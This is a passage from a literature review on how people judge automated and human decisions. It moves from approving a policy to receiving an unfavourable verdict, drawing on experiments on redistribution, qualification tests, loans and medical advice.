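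A general question about policy usually concerns people of this kind. When the pollster asked the Belfast claimant about sharing data on benefit claimants, she had no particular claimant in mind. Matching travel records against a list probably sounded like a job that computers do well without personal attention, as in the first row of the table. When her own payment stopped, it mattered that she had come home through Dublin. She may now think the same task requires someone to look at individual circumstances, as in the second row. The difference between the two rows is 0.70, over three times the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found. But the rows compare different tasks, and nobody has shown that individuals change how they see the same task after a decision about them.

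#### Whether the finding replicates

The contrast between oneself and an average person has held up in at least one other experiment, in which Hudecek and colleagues found that people preferred human doctors only for themselves. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (2023) extends the idea to systems that judge people, which is closer to the situation of someone facing an automated decision. Its participants underestimated how many other people shared their moral profile. They also believed that an AI would be less accurate for unusual profiles, and so expected it to get theirs wrong. If that is typical, many people who fear being misjudged are more ordinary than they think. They could believe without contradiction that a system is accurate for most people but will be wrong about them.

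Other results are less supportive. Pezzo, Brooks and Beckstead (2021) asked 172 people to imagine having a suspicious mole and choosing between waiting for a doctor and using an AI device. Those who feared that the device would overlook something unique about them were more reluctant to use it. But a general sense of being unique made no difference, contrary to what Longoni and colleagues had found. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed two representative European samples. About one in ten people would have used an AI physician instead of a human one. Fear that the AI would neglect their uniqueness did not help explain who chose it, but a feeling that human doctors neglected it did.

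The two remedies, personalisation and keeping a doctor in charge, also have mixed records. In a US experiment described in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), 52.9% chose a human doctor over an AI clinic. Telling people that the clinic would listen carefully to their values and way of life multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.27, which would raise a 50% share to 56%. Telling them that the AI was more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds by 1.48, which would raise a 50% share to 60%. Personalisation reduced the resistance but did not remove it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) notes that some experiments find AI-assisted care with a doctor in charge as acceptable as care from a doctor alone, while others find that people trust the doctor less once they know about the AI.

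Researchers have also argued about how strong the resistance is. In three of the studies by Longoni and colleagues, participants chose between a human and an AI provider on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that whenever participants knew the AI was more accurate, the average was between 4.6 and 6.0, so they preferred the AI, though less strongly than they would have preferred an equally superior human. Longoni and colleagues (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never claimed that people always reject AI, only that people weigh it as a drawback against accuracy and price. Both sides therefore accept that better performance can outweigh the aversion. In the experiment with the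 mole, people would even accept a device less accurate than the doctor if it saved them a wait of two hours or more.

### Choosing a tool and being judged by one

A constant dislike of machines cannot produce an endorsement gap. Suppose people rate a policy of automated decisions at 60 out of 100 and the same policy with human officials at 65. After a refusal, they rate the machine's verdict at 35 and the official's at 40. They prefer humans by 5 points throughout, and the gap is 25 points whether a machine or an official decides, so none of it is due to the machine. If they had rated the machine's verdict at 30 instead, its gap would have been 30 points, with 5 due to the machine. The average d of −0.21 measures how much people prefer humans, not whether that preference grows after a verdict, so it does not show which case is closer to the truth.

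Seeing errors and uniqueness neglect could both widen the gap between people's approval of automated decisions in general and their acceptance of decisions about themselves. A person may not see an error, or think about what makes her case unusual, until she receives a decision. Of the factors in this research, these two are the most likely to explain some of the gap, but how much they explain is unknown because the experiments did not follow people from approving a policy to receiving a decision under it.

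The participants were also in a different position from people who are subject to a decision. In the study of business school admissions, they acted as officials reading students' files. An official who makes hundreds of predictions wants the method with the lowest average error, but a student with only one application may reasonably care more about whether anyone noticed something odd in her file.

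Users of an algorithm also have options that people subject to its decisions lack. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly. A claimant cannot adjust her own eligibility score, and she usually cannot take her claim to a different system if she dislikes the one assessing it.

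Judging by their titles, about 17 of the 83 articles in the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues concern people in the claimant's position, whom a system selects, schedules or manages. Most of these people are job applicants or employees. But asking applicants how fair an automated interview seems is different from asking them again after it has turned them down. Experiments on income redistribution, in which people choose a decision maker and are then subject to its decision, come closer to the second situation.

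In their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the right answer after each practice prediction, so they knew when the model was wrong and by how much. But someone who is refused a loan never finds out whether she would have repaid it. If she is confident that she would have, she will probably count the refusal as an error, even if the bank's model is accurate and a human lender would have refused her too.

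## Experiments in which people choose a decision maker and then receive its decision

Economists often study redistribution by letting people earn money in an experiment and then having someone else decide how much each person keeps. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) used this method to study whether people prefer a human or an algorithm to make that decision, and how they rate the result. Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time but rated human decisions slightly higher than the algorithm's. This looks like a small endorsement gap, although the choice and the rating measure different things.

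### Earning, choosing and receiving

The 192 people who earned money in the experiment took part online, and nearly all were students from a participant pool in Hamburg. Each did three tasks, which represented luck, effort and talent. The luck task was a coin toss that paid 100 tokens for heads. The effort task, counting the zeros in two grids of digits, paid up to 200, and the talent task paid 100 for solving one puzzle from an intelligence test. A token was worth between 1 and 6 cents depending on the task, but participants learned the rates only at the end, so they could not tell which tokens were worth the most while earning them.

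The researchers then put participants in pairs, showed them what each had earned, and asked both whether a human or an algorithm should decide on a fair redistribution. If the two disagreed, a random draw settled it. Everyone did this six times with different partners and saw the six decisions only afterwards. Participants rated each decision on seven-point scales for how happy they were with it and how fair they thought it was. One of the six decisions, picked at random, determined their pay.

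The researchers paid 20 other participants a flat fee to act as the human decision makers and told them to make a fair decision. To build the algorithm, the researchers asked 506 people in Britain and Germany how hypothetical pairs should divide their tokens, and used the answers as probabilities. For example, when one player had earned 100 effort tokens and the other none, 76% of respondents left the tokens where they were and 22% split them equally, so the algorithm chose these options with probabilities of 76% and 22%. It made a separate random draw for each type of token. Participants did not know about the draws and had read only that the algorithm would apply the decision patterns of several hundred survey respondents.

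### One pair and four fair divisions

People can disagree about what is fair here because they disagree about what a person should be held responsible for, which is how Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden (2010), in *Responsibility for what?*, explain the difference between fairness ideals. Chugunova and Luhan used four principles to classify the decisions:

- a libertarian lets people keep everything they earned, including by luck;
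- a meritocrat shares out the luck tokens but lets people keep what they earned by talent and effort;
- a choice egalitarian shares out luck and talent tokens, and lets people keep only what they earned by effort;
- an egalitarian shares out everything.

The table shows how the principles apply to an example pair of players. The example comes from the instructions for the human decision makers, which are in the working paper version, Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2022). Player A did well at the puzzle, while player B won the coin toss and counted more zeros.

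| Principle | Luck tokens (A, B) | Talent tokens (A, B) | Effort tokens (A, B) | Total (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian (no change) | 0, 100 | 100, 0 | 100, 200 | 200, 300 |
| Meritocratic | 50, 50 | 100, 0 | 100, 200 | 250, 250 |
| Choice egalitarian | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 100, 200 | 200, 300 |
| Egalitarian | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 150, 150 | 250, 250 |

If the decision maker picks the meritocratic division, a meritocrat will think it fair that B gives up 50 tokens, half of the winnings from the coin toss. A libertarian will object that B won the toss honestly. A choice egalitarian will object that A keeps 100 tokens for an ability she did nothing to acquire. Both players end up with 250 tokens, but even an egalitarian may be unhappy, because A's talent tokens might turn out to be worth six times as much as B's effort tokens.

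Now suppose the decision maker shares out only the talent tokens, so that A ends up with 150 tokens and B with 350. This division fits none of the four principles, and it is hard to think of another that would support it. Someone who believes A does not deserve a reward for her talent should surely also believe B does not deserve one for a coin toss.

### Why most participants chose the algorithm

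Chugunova and Luhan had predicted that people would prefer a human decision maker unless they feared bias, because earlier research had found that people particularly dislike algorithms making moral decisions. To vary the fear of bias, they first asked everyone whether they preferred a painting by Klee or one by Kandinsky. In some sessions, the two players and the potential human decision maker could see each other's picks. Psychologists have found that people sometimes favour their own group even when the groups are this trivial.

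Participants chose the algorithm about as often when the picks were hidden (63%) as when they were visible (64%). The figure was 63% among those who shared the human's taste when their partner did not, and 65% among those who did not share it when their partner did. Participants had noticed the paintings, since ratings of the decisions were about a third of a point lower when the picks were visible. But taste in art is a mild basis for prejudice, and someone who expects officials to discriminate by race or religion might care much more about avoiding a human.

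Participants who had earned more than their partner by effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose a human. They may have expected a person to appreciate what it had taken to earn the tokens. But participants' choices did not depend on how many of the principles would have led to them losing tokens, so most do not seem to have calculated which decision maker would leave them better off.

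A simpler explanation is that the algorithm offered the pooled opinion of several hundred people, whereas the human was one stranger. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that participants were avoiding the risk of an eccentric individual, since cautious participants chose the algorithm no more often than others. This is fairly weak evidence, because a person does not have to be cautious to think that a large survey is a better guide to fairness than one student's opinion. If participants chose the algorithm for this reason, their choice does not show a preference for automated decisions.

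#### Wanting someone who can change the rule

Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), in *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, made a cleaner comparison by starting the human and the computer from the same rule. In their first study, 60 students were to earn money in pairs by positioning sliders on a screen, and a random draw would double the earnings of one member of each pair. Another 30 students had each proposed a rule for dividing such earnings, and the computer had drawn one of the proposals. Without knowing the rule, the workers could choose to have the computer apply it or to have a human decide, who could replace the rule after seeing how the pair had done. Choosing either option cost 10 cents, and having no preference was free.

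Here 55% of the workers paid for the human, 18% paid for the computer and 27% expressed no preference. A second study, with 58 workers, changed one thing. The human could still replace the rule, but would lose a €10 payment for doing so. Now only 14% chose the human, 19% chose the computer and 67% had no preference. The workers in the first study apparently valued the human's freedom to depart from the rule, and cared much less about having a human involved. (A few may have had a slight preference that was not worth 10 cents.)

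The human decision makers rarely used this freedom. In the first study, only four of 20 replaced the rule, and all four went back to the one they had proposed before seeing any results. These four seem to have been applying their own general views rather than responding to the particular pair. If the workers hoped the decision maker would make an exception for them, they mostly did not get one.

Most people chose the algorithm in one experiment and the human in the other. The human had discretion in both, so discretion alone cannot explain the difference. But the algorithms were described very differently. The Hamburg participants read about an algorithm that drew on hundreds of people's views about the same tasks they had done. The workers in the other experiment were offered a computer that would apply an unknown rule, proposed by one student before anyone had started work. Respondents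 to a poll about whether "an algorithm" should make a decision have to imagine one kind or the other.

### How participants rated the decisions

Chugunova and Luhan compared the six ratings each person gave to estimate how several features of a decision affected its ratings. The table shows the main estimates, in points on the seven-point scales. Each estimate holds the other features constant, including how many tokens of each type were transferred.

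| Feature of the decision | Effect on satisfaction | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A human made it | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| The participant lost tokens overall | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| It fitted none of the four principles | −0.78 | −1.38 |

The preference for human decisions is small. A quarter of a point is the average difference that would result if one participant in four rated the algorithm one point lower and the rest rated both the same. The fairness figure drops to between 0.12 and 0.14 in analyses that compare different people as well as the same person's ratings, and could then be due to chance.

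Participants rated decisions no higher when they came from the kind of decision maker they had asked for. Having a choice also made no difference to ratings, compared with sessions in which the researchers imposed a human or the algorithm. This counts against the idea that people accept a decision more readily because they agreed to the system that produced it, at least when agreeing took one click.

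Before seeing the results, participants had stated which division they would consider fair for each pair. Surprisingly, their fairness ratings were not measurably lower when the actual decision differed from this division, so an egalitarian could still rate a libertarian decision as fair.

### Decisions that fit no principle

In comments left with their ratings, some participants objected to decisions that mixed principles by redistributing talent or effort tokens but not luck tokens. One of them had gained from such a decision and still thought it unfair to the other player.

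The most likely explanation is that people can attribute a principled decision to a difference of opinion. If B loses half her luck tokens, she can see the decision maker's reasoning, even if she would have kept the tokens. If A loses half her talent tokens while B keeps what she won in a coin toss, A can find no reason for the decision. Redistribution has no correct answer, so a decision maker cannot get it wrong in the way a forecaster can, but a decision with no discernible reason is close to an error.

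Of the algorithm's decisions, 13% fitted no principle, compared with 3% of the human decisions, because the algorithm made a separate draw for each type of token. This means that its decisions can be inconsistent even if it was trained on the views of consistent people. Suppose, for example, that half of the survey respondents had been strict libertarians and the other half strict egalitarians. The algorithm would have shared out each type of token with a probability of one half, regardless of what it did with the others. For a pair who differed on all three types, this gives eight equally likely decisions, of which only four fit a principle.

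The draws also meant that two identical pairs could receive different decisions. Chugunova and Luhan speculate that participants chose the algorithm because they expected it to treat all cases alike. If so, many of them misunderstood how it worked, and they could later give its decisions a low rating without being inconsistent. The same would be true of someone who approves of a benefit check without knowing its error rate and later objects to its decision.

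Chugunova and Luhan found no sign that participants judged mixed decisions more harshly when they came from the algorithm. But only 3% of the human decisions were mixed, so the comparison rests on about a dozen ratings of mixed human decisions. The apparent conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans may therefore not be real.

They also suggest that an algorithm with consistent principles could overcome the lower ratings, but their own estimates imply that this would close only about half the gap. The algorithm is rated 0.24 points less fair because it isn't human, and about 0.14 points less fair because it made more mixed decisions (a difference of 10 percentage points, at 1.38 points per mixed decision), for a total gap of 0.38. Mixed decisions were 13% of the algorithm's decisions, so removing them all would raise its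 rating by 0.18 points (13% of 1.38) and leave it about 0.2 behind.

### Divisions with a mathematical guarantee

Algorithms that never mix principles already exist, and people do not always consider their results fair. In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) studied Spliddit, a website that divides rent, chores, goods or credit by methods with mathematically proven properties, such as envy-freeness, which means that nobody would rather have another person's share.

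To divide snacks, for instance, each person assigns them a total of 1,000 points. Suppose Ana gives 600 points to the chocolate and 400 to the crisps, while Ben does the reverse. Ana gets the chocolate and Ben gets the crisps, so each has a share they value at 600 points and would not swap. But if the chocolate were five expensive bars and the crisps a single bag, Ben might still feel that he had got the worse share.

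In the first study, 55 people divided real and hypothetical things in this way. They then rated their agreement that their own share was fair on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.04, and 30% answered 4 or lower, including some who were neutral at 4. About two thirds of participants treated an even division as essential to fairness, whatever people's preferences. One of them, who had received more than the others, said that this was nice but not fair.

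The proof behind the guarantee was valid, but it also assumed that people report their preferences accurately and care only about their own share. Some participants exaggerated, for example by saying they would rather cook ten times than dust once. Others tried to outguess the system, or wanted to give something up for a person who cared more, a wish that Spliddit could not take into account.

In the second study, groups of two to five people, 103 in all, had to wash dishes, mop a floor and sort rubbish in a kitchen laboratory. Some groups divided the work with Spliddit and others by talking. Participants rated the fairness of their own share at 4.76 on average with Spliddit and at 6.0 after a discussion. That difference is about five times as large as the one between human and algorithmic decisions in Hamburg.

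Not all of this can be attributed to the algorithm. In the Hamburg experiment, a stranger or an algorithm made the decision, and participants had no say either way. In the chores experiment, the alternative to the algorithm was for participants to discuss the chores and decide for themselves. Several said that their chores were fair because they had volunteered for them, including one who admitted to having got a bad deal. If a third party had imposed the same chores, participants might have thought them no fairer than Spliddit's. People who tended to lead conversations thought discussion produced much fairer results for the group than the algorithm did, whereas quieter people saw little difference.

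Lee and Baykal asked participants about fairness when they learned their chores and again after they had done them. Doing the chores did not change the ratings, but the work was light and participants had known from the start exactly what it would be.

### A few euros at stake

All of these experiments involved small amounts of money. At the exchange rates used in most of the Hamburg sessions, player A in the example would have received €8 under the libertarian division and €10.50 under the meritocratic one. The average payment was €8.72 for 45 minutes. A claimant whose benefits stop for two months has far more reason to reject the decision. The volunteers were also young and mostly well educated, and not typical of benefit claimants.

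Participants in the Hamburg experiment could not reject a decision, appeal it or ask for another decision maker, and a low rating had no consequences. The experiment therefore shows that people liked the algorithm's decisions slightly less, but not that they refused to accept them. Participants also made all six choices before seeing any decision. A seventh choice at the end would have shown whether the people who had chosen the algorithm still wanted it.

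The money influenced the ratings even though the amounts were small. Being left with fewer tokens lowered satisfaction by 0.52 points, and larger losses lowered it further. By these estimates, a loss of 50 talent tokens lowered satisfaction by about 1.2 points in total, more than the 0.78 for a decision without a principle. Mixed decisions had the strongest effect on fairness ratings, but a moderate loss could have a larger effect on satisfaction.

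The experiment also separated the effect of money from the effect of the principle behind a decision, which few others do. After participants had rated all six decisions, the researchers revealed the exchange rates and asked them to rate again the one that determined their pay. Participants now knew the decision's value in euros, but the decision maker, the division of tokens and the principle behind it were unchanged. In Chugunova and Luhan's working paper, most people's second ratings were close to their first, but the more money a participant had received, the more her ratings of both fairness and satisfaction rose.

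## Experiments that vary whether the verdict is good or bad for the person

Other researchers have tested the effect of losing more directly than the Hamburg redistribution experiment did, by randomly assigning people good or bad verdicts. In most of these experiments, the verdict matters far more than whether a person or a machine decided it, and people sometimes react less badly to a refusal from an algorithm than to one from a human.

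### Passing and failing at random

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, ran their experiment with 579 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They told the workers that the site was trying out a new algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks.

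Participants first read how the algorithm had been developed and saw a table of its error rates. For half of them, the table showed error rates of about 6% for every group. For the other half, it showed large differences between groups, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Participants had to pass a quiz on this information before continuing. They then predicted their own result and entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could look up their work history. Next they were told whether the algorithm had passed them, though a program had drawn the results at random. Finally, they answered six questions about the fairness and quality of the process on seven-point scales.

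People who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points lower than people who passed. People who had seen the unequal error rates rated it 0.40 points lower than people who had seen the equal ones. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so failing lowered them by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. That gap is about three times the average preference for humans over AI in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, though the two figures come from different kinds of question.

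The comparison with bias depends on how much bias the researchers chose to show. They tested only one biased table, using error rates from a real computer vision system, and a more extreme table might have lowered the algorithm's rating by more than a point. The table also didn't show whether the errors helped or harmed the groups that suffered more of them. A bad verdict can therefore outweigh clear evidence of bias, but it may not always do so.

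A claimant who knows nothing about a system's error rate has good reason to think worse of the system after one mistake. But these workers had seen a table with the algorithm's error rate, so those who failed and believed the table should have changed their minds mainly about themselves. Suppose a worker is 90% sure that she deserves to pass, and the algorithm wrongly fails 6% of deserving workers and wrongly passes 6% of the others. If it fails her, she should now put the chance that she deserved to pass at only 36%. Many participants may not have believed the table, however.

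Disappointed expectations do not explain the result either. Among the 153 participants who had predicted that they would fail, those who did fail gave lower ratings than those who did not. Their ratings were the lowest of all, even though the algorithm's decision matched their prediction. Some may have expected to fail because they already thought the process was unfair. One woman over 54 wrote that her age and sex put her at a double disadvantage.

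In describing the algorithm to participants, Wang and colleagues varied who had built it, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, how much the organisation published about it, and whether staff considered each case after the algorithm had. Together these features explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Participants disagreed about whether human involvement made decisions fairer or let in more bias, and these opposing views could have cancelled out on average.

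The verdict seemed to matter less to the 70 participants with more than a bachelor's degree, whose ratings barely depended on whether they passed. Wang and colleagues suggest that education helps people think beyond their own interest. However, they tested 22 combinations of personal characteristics with the verdict or the bias. Three were significant, and about one would be by chance alone, so this result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

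Two features of the design limit what it shows about the endorsement gap. No group rated the algorithm without receiving a result, so the difference of 1.03 points may combine a drop among people who failed with a rise among people who passed. If workers with no result would have rated it halfway between, failing lowered ratings by only about half a point. The experiment also measured a change in people's opinion of the policy, because its questions were about the process and none asked whether the participant's own result was fair. Someone like the Belfast claimant, who may think that the check is right but that it got her case wrong, could not have said so.

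### Bias in favour of one's own group

If people judge a system by what it does for them, they might also excuse a bias that helps people like them. *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Utz, 2024) tested this in two experiments with about 600 and 400 participants. Participants imagined applying for a large loan from a bank that used an algorithm, and saw how often the algorithm mistakenly gave loans to people who could not repay them. In one version of the first experiment, this happened with 10.8% of men and 6.2% of women, so the algorithm was more lenient towards men. In another, the rates were almost equal. The second experiment used a wider gap, with rates of 12.8% for men and 4.2% for women.

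Utz predicted that women would object more than men to the lenient treatment of men, but they didn't. In both experiments, men and women gave the biased algorithm almost the same rating, between 5.1 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale of how far it disadvantaged certain groups. Women rated the unbiased algorithm as more discriminatory than men did, by about half a point each time. Women may have expected a lending algorithm to discriminate regardless of the figures.

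Participants also rated how permissible it was for the algorithm to make such decisions. Men recognised the bias but hardly lowered this rating, which Utz interprets as a subtle sign of self-interest. This is doubtful, because women hardly lowered theirs either. In the second experiment, the bias lowered the average rating by 0.25 points among men and 0.19 among women. Among participants who had correctly understood which group the algorithm favoured, the rating fell by 0.64 points among men and 0.26 among women. If self-interest were the cause, men's ratings should have fallen less than women's, though the difference could be due to chance.

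Many participants did not understand whom the algorithm favoured. In the first experiment, only 47% of those who saw the algorithm that favoured men could say so afterwards, and 29% thought it favoured women. This confusion might have hidden a self-serving pattern. But Wang and colleagues required participants to pass a quiz on the description and got a similar result. Their biased table was worse for women, and men marked the algorithm down for it about as much as women did.

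So people seem to be influenced much more by their own result than by their group's advantage. Self-interest would explain this, since a somewhat better chance of a loan is worth much less than the loan itself, and nobody in the experiments by Utz received a decision. It also suggests that people can judge a rule fairly impartially when they don't know how it will affect them.

### Course topics from an AI or a lecturer

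All the participants in these experiments judged an algorithm, so they might have reacted the same way to a bad verdict from a human. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) compared reactions to AI and human decisions in 39 real courses at a German university. At the start of term, students entered their preferences for presentation or project topics in an online tool. In some courses the lecturer announced that an AI would allocate the topics and that the lecturer would have no say. In others the lecturer claimed to be allocating them personally, and paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. The same simple matching algorithm made every allocation.

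The 329 students in the analysis rated the allocation's fairness at 3.71 out of 5 on average if they thought an AI had made it and 3.78 if they thought the lecturer had. A small difference like this might mean no real effect exists or that the study was too small to find one. Esch and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The fairness ratings were about five times as likely if the decision maker made no difference as if it made one. The results for trust, satisfaction and outrage were similar. An assurance from the lecturer that the process was fair also made no difference.

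By contrast, students who considered their topic favourable rated the allocation as much fairer. In this setting, the relationship was the same whether an AI or a lecturer allocated the topics. The data were about 11 times as likely if favourability mattered equally with both as if it mattered more with one of them.

But the researchers did not assign good and bad topics at random. They asked students afterwards how favourable the allocation had been for them, and a student who was annoyed by the process may have liked her topic less. Her original ranking of the topic would have been a more independent measure. The stakes were also low, since a student who gets her fourth choice of presentation topic has not lost much, and average outrage was only about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

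### When the machine softens the blow

Other experiments have found that the decision maker matters mainly when the verdict is good, which simple algorithm aversion would not predict. Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Thumbs Up or Down*, studied customers who applied for something, such as a loan or club membership. Across ten studies, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?*, people felt better about a company when a person accepted them than when an algorithm did. When they were turned down, they were about equally unhappy with either. Managers had expected using an algorithm to do the most harm when the news was bad.

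*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) instead found a difference when the decision went against the person. It reports six experiments with 2,794 people, most of whom imagined a dispute or an accident at work. In one experiment, 421 American adults imagined that they and a colleague both claimed credit for a project, with a bonus at stake. A human resources manager or an AI system then decided for or against them. Participants rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision maker was on a seven-point scale. When they lost, they rated the AI 0.53 points higher than the manager. When they won, they rated it 0.31 points lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

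Participants who lost rated the manager 2.35 points lower than participants who won did, but for the AI the difference was 1.51 points. In a similar experiment with 177 students in Asia, the differences were 1.84 and 0.89 points. Losing had a large effect in every case, but a smaller one when a machine made the decision.

The AI's advantage depended on what participants were told about the AI and the manager. In those two experiments, the manager had ten years of experience and the AI had learned from ten years of personnel data, so some participants may have thought that the AI knew more. When Choi and Chao later gave both the same company manuals, the AI was still ahead after a bad decision, but by only about 0.3 points. In that experiment, a third group read a warning that AI can learn to copy the biases of human managers. The warning seems to have removed about half of the AI's advantage,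 although Choi and Chao conclude that it removed the advantage altogether. Their coding compares each group with the average of all three. The AI was 0.14 above that average, the AI with the warning was 0.01 above it, and the manager was therefore 0.15 below it.

The evidence that people accept a machine's bad decisions more readily is also weaker than the evidence that they rate the machine as fairer. Choi and Chao asked how acceptable the decision was, but they emphasise an indirect effect. People rated the AI as fairer, and those who gave higher fairness ratings also found the decision more acceptable. Overall acceptance could still be the same for both decision makers if something else about the AI, such as its coldness, lowered acceptance as much as its apparent fairness raised it.

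In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) studied customers who received offers that were better or worse than they expected. People were more satisfied and more likely to buy after a disappointing offer if it came from an AI, but responded better to a human when the offer was better than expected. Gaczek, Pozharliev and colleagues (2023) found something similar with medical results, which the American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises. People were less willing to follow an AI than a human when the advice was that their symptoms needed no care, and more inclined to follow it when the advice was that something was wrong.

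| Study | After good news | After bad news | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esch and colleagues | No difference | No difference | Fairness, trust and feelings |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Human preferred | Little or no difference | The company |
| Choi and Chao | No clear difference | AI preferred | Fairness of the decision maker |
| Garvey and colleagues | Human preferred | AI preferred | Satisfaction and likelihood of buying |
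| Gaczek and colleagues | Human preferred | Weaker preference for a human | Willingness to follow advice |

The results in the table conflict less than they seem to. In every row except the first, AI compares better with a human when the news is bad than when it is good. If people's reactions drop less after a refusal from a machine, the machine narrows the difference between winners' and losers' reactions. Algorithm aversion could explain an endorsement gap only if the preference for humans grew after a bad verdict, and in these studies it shrinks, disappears or reverses.

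Choi and Chao suggest that their results differ from those of Yalcin and colleagues because the stakes were different. Applicants to a club hope to gain something new, whereas an employee in a dispute may lose a position she already has. On this account, people pay attention to who made the decision when they gain something new or lose something they had. Researchers could test this at a benefits agency, which both refuses new claims and stops existing payments. The machine should have an advantage only when existing payments are stopped. But the distinction does not fit all of Choi and Chao's own experiments well, because a bonus for a new project looks more like a gain.

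The choice of questions may be a better explanation. Two of the three questions Choi and Chao used to measure fairness were about bias and impartiality, and people expect machines to be impartial. A rejected applicant might rate an algorithm as completely impartial and still be angry with the company that used it.

### Fairness, credit and ill will

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for these results, not all of which explain the same findings. The broadest is that people judge a decision as fair partly because it benefits them. People who lose look for flaws in how the decision was made, which winners have little reason to do. This can explain the large difference between winners and losers, whoever makes the decision, and why workers who expected to fail still thought the algorithm fairer if they passed.

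Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, tested whether this self-serving tendency extends to machines. In three experiments, 1,880 Americans judged financial decisions made by an AI or a human, and the researchers varied whether participants had an interest in the outcome. Participants favoured decisions that served their interests, but less strongly when an AI had made them. Miazek and Bocian attribute the difference to people liking the AI less and seeing less of a mind in it. If people like whoever gives them money, and therefore think that person fairer, then granting a request will raise a program's perceived fairness less than a person's, and refusing one will lower it less.

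Yalcin and colleagues instead emphasise how people explain their successes and failures. An accepted applicant wants to think that she earned it, which is easier if a person has recognised her merits. A rejected applicant wants to blame something other than herself, and she can blame a biased official as easily as a crude algorithm. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the preference for human approval is a little ironic, because approval from an objective machine might seem better evidence of merit. To test the idea, the researchers told participants that a country club had accepted them. The participants felt better about the club if a person called Sam had reviewed their application than if a plain algorithm had, but an algorithm with a cartoon face and the name Sam did about as well as the person.

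A third explanation is that people see no ill will in a machine. According to *Bad News?*, customers assume that an AI is neither selfish when it makes a poor offer nor kind when it makes a generous one, so they react less strongly to both. Choi and Chao's related finding comes from the one experiment where participants received an actual verdict. They had 218 students click on dots on a screen, then told all of them that their practice round was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more. Students rated an AI assessor as fairer than a research assistant, partly because they considered the AI unemotional.

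These explanations predict different results in at least three situations:

- **A humanlike machine that refuses someone.** If machines escape blame because people see no intentions in them, a name and a face should make a refusal feel worse. If people can blame any decision maker equally easily, it should make no difference. The country club cannot settle this, because it accepted everyone, and both explanations predict that a humanlike algorithm gets more credit for good news.
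- **A decision that does not reflect on the person.** Nobody can take much credit for getting her preferred course topic, or for a travel record that shows no long absence. A human should then have no advantage when the news is good. This fits the results of Esch and colleagues, but so do other explanations, since a lecturer who matches topics to preferences has little room for ill will either.
- **A human with no discretion.** An official who merely reads out the result of a fixed formula cannot be acting out of spite. If ill will is what matters, such an official should get as mild a reaction as a machine.

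The medical results probably need a separate explanation. If an AI wrongly sends a patient to a doctor, she loses an afternoon and the doctor will correct the mistake. If it wrongly tells her to stay at home, nobody may notice until she is seriously ill. Patients can reasonably want more proof before accepting advice to stay at home, particularly from an unfamiliar source. Gaczek and colleagues found that the good news seemed less trustworthy and that anxiety about health made the effect stronger. This explanation doesn't assume that patients take credit for being healthy or suspect a doctor of malice.

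Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human, but people can lose confidence in a machine without blaming it. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) reports that consumers penalise a brand less when an algorithm rather than a person causes a harmful error. The Belfast claimant could think the computer is useless at reading travel records and still feel less insulted than if an official had accused her of lying. She might then be angry with the officials who chose to rely on it.

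### Imagined losses and real ones

The experiments suggest that much of the drop in approval between a policy and its verdict occurs because the verdict is unfavorable, and that it would also occur if human officials made the decisions. But most participants in the experiments by Choi and Chao only read about losing a bonus or job, so they did not face the consequences of a real loss, such as having to pay rent without a salary.

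The size of the loss may also affect whether people care that a machine made the decision. In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. The company let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. The AI's apparent fairness made its decision more acceptable only when they were dismissed. If this pattern holds at higher stakes, a claimant who loses her income might take some comfort from the machine's impartiality. She might equally want a person to listen to her, and researchers cannot tell which from responses to a brief story about an accident.

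Wang and colleagues came closest to giving a verdict with consequences, since their participants had reason to believe that a real qualification was at stake. Their random draw failed about half of the workers, though nearly three quarters had expected to pass. A real system with an error rate of 6% would mostly fail people who had some reason to expect to fail. Random verdicts may therefore provoke more disbelief than real ones, while small stakes may provoke less anger. It is unclear which of these distortions is larger.

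## Voice, explanation and appeal after an unfavourable decision

An agency that hands out benefits or loans has to refuse some people, but it can hear them before it decides, explain the refusal and let them appeal. Psychologists have studied the effects of fair procedures since the 1970s, and have found that people often accept an unfavourable decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair, including when a machine decides. However, some of these procedures make people more willing to accept a decision without improving the decision itself.

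### Why people want a say

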